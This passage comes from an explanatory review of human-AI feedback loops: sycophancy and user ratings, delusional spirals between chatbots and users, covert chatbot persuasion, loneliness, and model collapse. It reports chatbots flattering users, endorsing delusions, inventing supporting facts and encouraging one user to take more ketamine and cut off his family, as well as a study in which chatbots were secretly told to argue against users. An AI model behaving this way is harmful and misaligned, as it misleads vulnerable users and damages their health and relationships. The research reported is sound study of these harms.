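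Ratings can therefore correct some harms but not others. A user who sends a message written by Claude and regrets it may come back and click thumbs-down. Someone who has come to believe something false usually does not know it, and so has no reason to complain. (In severe cases, a chatbot and its user can build up a false belief together, as the next section explains.)

The study did not compare different answers to the same question, so the higher ratings may partly reflect the kinds of people and subjects involved. The same pattern appeared within each subject area, so the choice of subject is a less likely explanation.

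The researchers also tested whether a preference model would pass users' apparent taste for disempowering answers on to a new chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as the average answer, so in this test it did not reduce the problem, but it also did not amplify it, as raw thumbs-up ratings might have done. How strongly the feedback loop amplifies disempowerment therefore depends on how a company turns ratings into rewards, as well as on what users like.

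### When users demand the old model back

Users' approval also affects a chatbot through sales. A company that stops training on thumbs-up clicks can still lose customers if its new model is less flattering.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users said the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company restored GPT-4o within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers.

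The protest does not prove that these customers wanted flattery. OpenAI (2026) said that some had asked for more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model. But The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some had grown attached to a model known for its people-pleasing style.

The commercial pressure continued after GPT-4o returned. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman said that month that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that customers could soon choose a "friendly" personality, among others.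 OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use it in their own products. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. That figure probably understates its appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers and it was no longer the default for new conversations. Still, the retirement shows that customer demand did not force OpenAI to keep the model permanently.

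### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found it much better in simulated mental health crises. However, these tests covered emergencies, and a model that handles a crisis well can still tell a user that an ordinary quarrel was someone else's fault.

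The evidence on ordinary advice is less encouraging. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) included GPT-5 among the 11 models in the study's first version, a preprint with the same title. They ran the tests between March and August 2025. The Decoder noted that even the least sycophantic model endorsed users far more often than people did. GPT-5 therefore still endorsed users more often than people did, despite its more critical manner.

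Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common in rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This does not show that Claude became more sycophantic. As models improved, users may have had fewer technical failures to report, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their problems.

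None of these results gives a rate of sycophancy for the models of late 2026, so they cannot show whether revised training has reduced it. In *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a commentary published in November 2026, Hopkins, Modi and colleagues credit developers with studying sycophancy and adding safeguards, but describe these efforts as uneven, mostly led by developers and only partly transparent. They call for independent tests of sycophancy before release and public reporting of harms afterwards.

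## Can a chatbot and its user draw each other into false belief or isolation?

A chatbot and its user can form a feedback loop within a single conversation, because the user's messages shape the chatbot's replies, which shape what the user believes and writes next.

In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recount his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). They report that a support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 cases of this kind.

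Case histories cannot separate the chatbot's effect from what would have happened anyway. A loop requires the machine to pick up a person's error and people to pick up the machine's. The best controlled test of both steps used a much simpler task than conversation.

### How a small bias grew between people and a machine

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

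The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it called 65% of new arrays "more sad". A new group of people then judged arrays, saw the network's answer to each one and could change their own. The share of "more sad" answers they gave before seeing the network's rose from about 50% at the start to 61% by the last block of trials.

The network amplified the bias because its training labels were people's answers, which were correct only 63% of the time. The faces were therefore a poor guide to the labels, and the network could match more labels by giving the more common answer more often. If labels are random but 53% of them are "sad", a network that answers "sad" 53% of the time will match about 50% of them, while one that always answers "sad" will match 53%. When the researchers trained a network on such labels, it called every array sad. When they instead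 used accurate labels and switched 3% of them to "sad", making 53% "sad" again, the network's bias stayed at 3%.

The bias did not grow this way with human partners. People who studied the first group's answers then called 55% of new arrays more sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's 53%. The next group saw those people's answers and stayed at about 51%. Human partners were less biased than the network, and participants also changed their answers less often when they disagreed with a person (11% of the time) than with the network (33%). Answers from people did raise the bias, to about 55%, when the researchers presented them as coming from an AI.

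The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots was heading right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the share by 25 points pushed their estimates up by about 2 points. Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence from the two algorithms, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more, and people are unlikely to correct for an influence they haven't noticed.

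In the face experiment, the deviation from 50% grew nearly fourfold, from 3 points to 11, in one pass from people to the network and back. The researchers did not train a second network on the new answers, so they did not show that the growth would continue. It could not continue at that rate for long, because the deviation cannot exceed 50 points. People who judged alone also lost most of their bias after the first block, which suggests that practice reduces bias when no biased machine is present.

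### A model of a delusional spiral

The face network gave the same answer whatever its partner thought, but a chatbot can adapt to its user. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of that exchange. Suppose a user wonders whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and starts out undecided. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
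2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and may invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief.

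The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false belief.

A naive user assumes that every reply is an honest random pick, so each one shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4) toward or away from the false claim. She reaches 99% confidence in the false claim once misleading replies outnumber truthful ones by 12. With an honest chatbot, this happens in fewer than 1% of conversations.

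A sycophantic chatbot changes the balance of replies as her belief changes. If *q* is her present confidence in the false belief, the chance that the next reply supports it is

π*q* + 0.4(1 − π)

At a sycophancy rate of 0.5, an undecided user gets misleading replies 45% of the time, so the conversation tends to lead her towards the truth. If she is 80% sure of the false belief, she gets them 60% of the time, and the conversation tends to lead her further from it. The tipping point is 60% confidence in the false belief, and it falls to 52.5% at a sycophancy rate of 0.8. At a rate of 1, the chatbot always agrees, and half of all users end up convinced of the false belief. As a rough guide to real systems, Chandra and colleagues cite measured sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% for leading models.

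Below a sycophancy rate of about 0.17 there is no tipping point, but even at 0.1 the simulations produced more spirals than they did with an honest chatbot. Sycophancy at this low rate weakens the pull towards the truth, though it cannot reverse it.

To test whether the feedback loop mattered, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion. It also misled naive users, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero. Removing the user's influence on the replies therefore removed part of the harm, and the false claims alone accounted for the rest.

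One possible remedy is to limit the chatbot to true statements, so that it can only choose which of its two facts to share. A user who is worried about vaccines might then hear about a real allergic reaction and never about the large study that found no link with autism. When the user voices the false belief, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time, while a fact picked at random by an honest chatbot supports it 40% of the time. The limit made spirals rarer, but they remained more common than with an honest chatbot, even at a rate of 0.1.

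Another remedy is to warn the user. In the model, an informed user estimates the chatbot's sycophancy and discounts its replies accordingly. This made spirals much rarer, though they were still more common than the honest baseline at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5. Above 0.5 they declined, because constant agreement is easy to recognise. With both remedies in place, spirals remained less common than among naive users, but the truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the one that invented facts. The researchers suspect this is because selective truths are harder to detect. Torres's spiral continued even after he came to suspect his chatbot of flattery.

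Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper bound on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. Their model shows that a user doesn't have to be gullible or irrational to spiral into false belief. But the bound applies only to people in the simulated user's position, who hear only from the chatbot and never end the conversation early. A real person can ask a doctor, or can stubbornly ignore the evidence, which is bad reasoning but offers some protection against a spiral.

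Few people would also start out undecided about a belief as strange as Torres's. Someone who began 99% sure of the truth would need a surplus of 23 misleading replies instead of 12. The model therefore cannot predict how many people will spiral, and it leaves out most of what makes psychosis an illness, such as distress and hallucinations.

### What 390,447 messages show about influence

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, proposed that a person and a chatbot could reinforce each other's beliefs in a similar way. They tested the idea without human participants, in 300 simulated conversations where one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other.

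Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same pattern in real conversations. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated their logs, which contained 390,447 messages. A language model labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades with time. It has four paths of influence:

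| Path of influence | Initial strength | Half-life, in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Strength and accumulated influence are measured in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The half-life is measured in turns, counting only those of the user or chatbot being influenced.

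A user's delusional message has by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but less than a thousandth of that effect remains after five more replies. A chatbot's own delusional message still has about a quarter of its initial effect on the chatbot after five replies. Chatbots also produced such messages more often, so the effects accumulated. On average, the chatbot's influence on itself was almost three times as large as the influence along any other path.

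This is plausible, because a chatbot's earlier replies are part of its context. It also complicates the sycophancy explanation. A chatbot that only agreed with its user would stop supporting a delusion as soon as the user did, but one that stays consistent with its own replies may bring it back. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so the model omits the influence of the chatbot's own earlier replies, which was the strongest path in the real logs.

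Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of their model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, as if chatbots only echoed what people already believed. This version explained the messages much less well. The comparison is the most direct evidence so far that chatbots and users influence each other in such conversations, but it has three important weaknesses.

Most of the 19 people came from a support group for users who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The study therefore leaves out conversations in which a strange idea came up and then faded, so it cannot show how often a spiral develops or what the average user's loop looks like.

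The labels are also unreliable. About a third of the user messages that the language model marked as delusional were not delusional according to a majority of three human raters. The raters agreed only moderately with one another.

Most seriously, the method tests whether one side's messages help predict the other's later ones, and prediction does not prove cause. For example, a user who is becoming manic might write in an excited way that the labels do not yet count as delusional. The chatbot might respond to the mood by endorsing a grand theory, which the user then adopts. The chatbot would appear to have caused the belief, even if the user's illness would have produced a similar one anyway. An experiment could settle the question, but inducing delusions in people would be unethical.

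### Would the delusions have arisen anyway?

In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out that people with psychosis have long built books, films and new technologies into their delusions. A person who once believed that the television was sending messages might now believe the same of a chatbot. On this view, chatbots could change what delusions are about without increasing the number of people who have them.

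Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) reply in *Characterizing the spiral* that a chatbot, unlike a television, responds to its user. It can copy the user's language, tailor its ideas to that person and endlessly approve of them, so it may help construct the delusion. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Carlbring and Andersson also accept that sycophantic chatbots may reinforce psychotic thinking, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

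Individual cases seldom settle the question. The case report *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman who developed psychosis for the first time during immersive chatbot use. The psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped taking antipsychotic medication, restarted prescription stimulants and kept using chatbots heavily. Any of the three could have contributed to the relapse.

Hospital records give some idea of how common such cases are. The preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a search of Vanderbilt University Medical Center records from December 2022 to April 2026 that found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis". Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with it, as the rival view would predict.

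Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. Chatbots may have helped bring on those episodes, or people who were already becoming ill may have turned to chatbots. In 18 of the 28 cases, the raters thought AI had mainly amplified an existing problem. If so, the rival view may be right about where most of these delusions began but still understate the harm, because a feedback loop can worsen a delusion it did not start.

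The study later appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry*. It covered 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at the centre, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The preprint's 28 cases would be about 1 in 7,700 of them, but the true share is probably higher because clinicians do not always ask about chatbots. Neuroscience News reports that researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found several whose condition seemed to have worsened with chatbot use. PsyPost notes that doctors there did not routinely ask about technology either, and that these patients might have got worse anyway.

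*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports a much larger estimate from OpenAI, that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate comes from automated analysis of conversations and includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT. To find out whether chatbots cause new cases, researchers would need to compare the rate of first episodes among similar people who do and do not use them.

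### Why covert persuasion had so little effect

A chatbot that can help convince someone that the universe is false may still have little effect on ordinary opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people who used a specially built chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

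Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, with a margin of error that included zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

Much of the gap arose because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never saw it mentioned. Low exposure doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations after adjusting for who received the argument. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

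These results are good evidence against the fear that a few hidden remarks can gradually shift a whole population's views, but much weaker evidence about delusional spirals, in which the user chooses the subject and returns to it for hours while the chatbot agrees. The covert chatbot argued against its users, and its instructions did not change when their opinions did, so the experiment did not include the kind of feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues modelled.

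Users of the covert chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although their actual use had not fallen. Such reactions could weaken an attempt at manipulation. Flattery tends to have the opposite effect. In the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side.

### Does using AI make people lonelier?

Friends and relatives are often the first to question a strange belief. If chatbots reduce users' contact with them, users lose one of the main checks on escalating false beliefs.

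In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people have more social contact when they stop using AI. They recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and few used it mainly for company.

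Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely, and their in-person contact with people became more frequent by 0.18 standard deviations. Time spent working did not change significantly. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI, such as a recipe or ideas for work. But 42% of the two-week group's written comments described little or no change in their social lives.

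The effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in. Those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to become more sociable and reported accordingly. Uneven dropout also raises some doubt, since 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this. They also found that people who used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more from stopping, which is surprising if those hours displace human contact. People who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer did benefit more, perhaps because AI had become a larger part of their routines.

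The experiment tests whether AI use increases loneliness, but a feedback loop also requires lonely people to use AI more, which it doesn't test. Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group was still less lonely and reported using AI less, as a loop would predict. However, the usage logs that some participants shared showed no significant difference in AI use. Two weeks without AI could also have reduced later use by breaking a habit, whether or not people felt lonely.

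Folk and Dunn (2026) studied isolation in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, following more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for company. Greater use also predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but it did not predict a decline on the broader measure of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. Because chatbot use was not randomly assigned, another change in a person's life, such as a divorce, could explain both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

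Companion chatbots can also reduce loneliness, by about as much as interaction with another person does, according to research by De Freitas and colleagues described in Stanford Social Innovation Review. This is compatible with findings of harm if a chatbot provides comfort at the time but gradually replaces other company.

Sycophantic chatbots may contribute to isolation by making contact with other people seem less satisfying. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one, but they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate test, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and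 challenging chatbots, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best.

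## What happens when people and new models both learn from AI output?

A delusional spiral involves one user and one chatbot, but chatbot answers also spread beyond the conversation. People publish them, repeat them and write articles based on them, and developers train new models on the resulting text. AI output can therefore affect new models directly, as training data, or indirectly, by changing what readers believe, what they write and whether they write at all.

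### Model collapse in a bell curve

Model collapse is a loss of variety and accuracy over successive generations of models trained on the output of earlier ones. It can happen even in a model with only two parameters, the mean and variance of a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

A simulation can start with 100 random samples from a normal curve with a variance of 1. It fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. It then draws 100 samples from the new curve, fits again, and repeats.

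The fitted variance is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this figure tends to be too low. With 100 samples, its expected value is 99/100 of the previous variance:

expected variance after *t* generations = 0.99^*t*

After 100 generations, the variance is about 37% of the original. Rare values are affected most. A value more than three original standard deviations from the centre starts out as a 1-in-370 event, but is a 1-in-1.4-million event on a curve with the same centre and 37% of the variance.

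Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100. This keeps the expected variance at 1, but only because a few runs end up with a very large variance. A typical run still has only about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proved that even with this correction the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

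They also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. The models got worse at predicting real text and produced more text to which the original model gave a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

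### Keeping the original data

In most of this experiment, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding each new batch to all the earlier data. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with each generation when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated. Larger datasets alone did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large but wholly synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly.

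A simple linear model shows why. If the tenth batch is a tenth of all the data, its random error moves the fit only a tenth as far as it would if the model were fitted to that batch alone, so it adds a hundredth as much squared error. The total squared error after many generations is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

| Training data for each new model | Squared error after 100 generations (first model = 1) |
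|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only, always the same size | 100 |
| Latest synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 5.2 |
| Original data plus every synthetic batch so far | 1.6 |

Even with accumulation, error rose slowly in a test with pictures of faces, and the generated faces kept broad features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

### How much of the worry survives?

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. Two teams had looked at the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled and then levelled off, and disagreed about whether the model had collapsed. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a catastrophic decline is unlikely because developers keep older internet data after training a model and continue to improve their filters. Some of these researchers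 also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent.

Researchers expect models to lose some rare material, though they cannot say how much or how fast. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million. A random sample of a million documents will miss it 37% of the time, and if each sample replaces the last, the missed fact is gone for good. Keeping the original documents preserves the fact, but it makes up a smaller share of the total as synthetic text is added.

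Filtering helps when the filter adds information the model lacked. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) studied models that calculated properties of matrices or summarised news, and found that even imperfect checkers could prevent collapse by selecting the better outputs. If 10 of 100 generated answers are wrong and a checker removes 9 of them without rejecting any correct ones, the error rate falls from 10% to about 1%.

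The effect of training on synthetic text also depends on the kind of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that mixing one-third rephrased web text with two-thirds ordinary web text could make training considerably faster. Training only on synthetic "textbooks" gave worse results on many kinds of text. The study covered a single round of training, so it cannot show what would happen over many generations.

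The source of the data also matters when several models train on one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which an AI can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing, as long as all its sources ultimately rest on stable data. Mixing the output of several models is a weaker safeguard. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) found that mixing helped slightly when all the training data were synthetic, but not at all when half were.

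AI text on the web could plausibly cause a slow loss of rare knowledge. The popular fear that it will make future models useless is less plausible and poorly supported. Stored data can limit the loss of knowledge that people had already written down, but an archive from 2022 contains nothing about a programming tool released in 2026.

### Can a whole population lock in a false belief?

AI output can influence later models through people's beliefs, even if nobody publishes AI text. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them by repeating them with apparent authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. Eventually, a population could become so confident in a false belief that new evidence would hardly change people's minds.

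In one mathematical model, many users and one AI estimate an unknown number. In every round, each user makes a noisy measurement and tells the AI their current overall estimate. The AI combines these estimates and reports the result to everyone. Users treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence again.

Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each user's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's. The group locks in a false value if

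(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left side is the gain for one trip from users to the AI and back. When this gain is above 1, the weight of recycled evidence grows exponentially while the weight of new measurements grows only steadily, so the new measurements never gain enough weight to correct chance errors from the early rounds.

With 100 users, the threshold is reached when both weights are only 0.1. This assumes that the AI grows more confident with every user it learns from. If it averaged users' opinions instead, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and lock-in would occur only if λ₂ were above 1, that is, if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows. The result therefore depends heavily on how a real model combines what it learns from millions of people, which nobody has measured in these terms.

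The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions on four controversial topics from Reddit. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that could see all their opinions. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale. However, the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and the copies received no new evidence that could have changed their opinions.

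For evidence from real users, the team analysed 837,989 conversations from a free site that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, and tested whether the trend changed when the site switched to a new version of a model. After each of the three switches they could test, variety turned downward relative to its earlier trend. Over the whole year, it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the team followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

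These results suggest that a new model version can change what people write about. They do not show that it did so by repeating users' own beliefs back to them, because versions differ in many other ways. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and propose randomised experiments that would use a browser extension to alter chatbots' answers.

### When errors spread between AI and social networks

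People also talk to one another, which the lock-in model leaves out. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model a society in which people pass on errors from both AI and other people, and the AI retrains on the result. In the long run, their model reduces to two equations:

people's next error = *m* × people's error + *b* × AI's error

AI's next error = γ × AI's error + (1 − γ) × people's error

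Here γ is the weight of the AI's older training data. The other two terms are

*m* = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and *b* = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ)

where μ is the share of information that people get from AI, α is how much sharing amplifies an error, δ is the share of error that people correct or forget each round, and κ is the share of AI error that a filter removes. Small errors grow if *m* + *b* > 1.

Suppose people get half their information from AI, correct 20% of errors each round and amplify errors by a factor of 1.6 as they share them. Without a filter, *m* is 0.64 and *b* is 0.40. Their sum is 1.04, so errors grow. They would shrink if a filter removed more than 10% of the AI's error.

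But without AI, the same people would multiply errors by 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 each round, so errors would grow faster. In the model, if errors would die out among people alone, adding AI cannot make them grow, because the AI can only return the average error it has absorbed. Bos and Bosi conclude that a society that is stable without AI needs stronger filtering as it relies more on AI, but their formula gives a required filter of zero in all such cases.

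AI can still make errors last much longer. If sharing amplifies errors by a factor of only 1.1, they halve in about five rounds without AI. They take about 27 rounds if people get half their information from an AI that gives its older data a weight of 0.9. An AI that also added new errors would increase the total, as fresh mistakes did in the bank's loan model. Bos and Bosi do not estimate any of these quantities from data.

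### Tracing the "knowledge collapse" headlines

In October 2026, TechRadar published Cawley's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity*, whose headline said research showed that a "vicious cycle" could cause global "knowledge collapse". The research is very probably the study described six days earlier in a University of Copenhagen press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). The underlying paper, *What and Whose Knowledge?* by Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), is more encouraging than the headline.

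Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 ways each and split the answers into 70 million claims. They grouped claims with the same meaning, then calculated how many equally common claims would give the same variety. The average was 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model, and 3,110 for up to 40 web pages from a Google search. Search was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, and GPT-5 was 15.7% less varied than search. The press release incorrectly gave the second figure as 18.7%. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers' method probably understated the variety of search.

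Variety increased over about three years in most model families, rather than collapsing. The study compared the whole pool of answers with the whole pool of pages, but one person may read only the first search result. False claims also count towards variety as much as true ones.

The paper measured how varied models' output is. It did not test for a vicious cycle, in which people go on to write less varied text and training on that text makes later models' output less varied too. But it does identify a place where such a cycle could start. Models gave more varied answers when they could look up web pages first, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If AI-written pages come to dominate search results, that benefit could disappear even if no one retrains a model.

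Removing AI-written pages would not fully solve this. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then writes the article without AI help. A detector would correctly classify the article as human writing, even though the list came from ChatGPT. Journalists have long copied one another's lists, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

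### What happens when people stop writing the answers

When programmers ask a chatbot instead of using the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, they get the answer privately and don't leave a public solution that others can find and models can learn from.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russian and Chinese, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. A before-and-after count alone would also have included any decline that had other causes.

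Chatbots appear to have replaced more than easy or repeated questions, whose loss might not matter. Posts by experienced users fell about as much as those by beginners, and the average quality of posts, judged by users' votes, did not change significantly. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline at Stack Overflow, but none in comparable Reddit communities. They suggest that people keep contributing where they also value the company of other members.

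*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) describes an economic model of this process. A doctor who works through a difficult case helps the patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. AI can replace the doctor's effort in helping the patient without adding to that knowledge. Shared knowledge then deteriorates, and eventually so does the AI that depends on it. In the model, collapse follows only if people sharply reduce their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs. Public posting fell substantially in the Stack Overflow figures, but programmers who post less may be learning just as much.

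No one has shown that the missing forum posts made later models worse at programming. Chatbots also learn from manuals and published code, and users' questions and corrections give their developers new data. But that data belongs to the company that runs the chatbot, so rivals and the public cannot search or correct it. People who get fast, patient answers in their own language may also gain more from chatbots than they lose from a quieter forum, especially if they would never have posted there.

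### Small-language Wikipedias

Wright and colleagues found that models' claims matched English Wikipedia more closely than the local-language edition for topics from five of eight countries. The local edition had no significant advantage for any of the eight. Languages with far fewer speakers have a more serious problem, because a few careless contributors can produce much of their online text.

Jacob Judah's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), an investigation for MIT Technology Review, describes the Wikipedia edition in Greenlandic, which about 57,000 people speak. When Kenneth Wehr took over the edition, it had around 1,500 articles, nearly all written by people who did not speak the language. Many of them had apparently pasted in machine translations. Some articles contained meaningless words, and one gave Canada's population as 41. Wehr deleted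 almost everything, and in 2025 Wikipedia's language committee agreed to his request to close the edition.

The problem extends beyond Greenlandic. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. These figures come from a few editors, not a random sample of pages, but they are high enough to matter to a developer who treats Wikipedia as clean human text.

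A translation program makes mistakes in a language that was rare in its training data, someone publishes the result on Wikipedia, and developers collect it to train the next program. In English, human writing would heavily dilute a few thousand bad articles, but in a small language they may be most of the training data, which makes the feedback loop much stronger. The bad articles may also drive away the speakers who could have corrected them.

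Judah's investigation documents the bad articles and explains how they can reach training data, but it does not measure how much worse they made any later translator. Better translation programs could also weaken the loop by making fewer mistakes. The Greenlandic case is therefore strong evidence that a possible source of training data was polluted, but weaker evidence that the bad articles led to worse translators and then to more bad articles.

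### Training on answers that a machine can check

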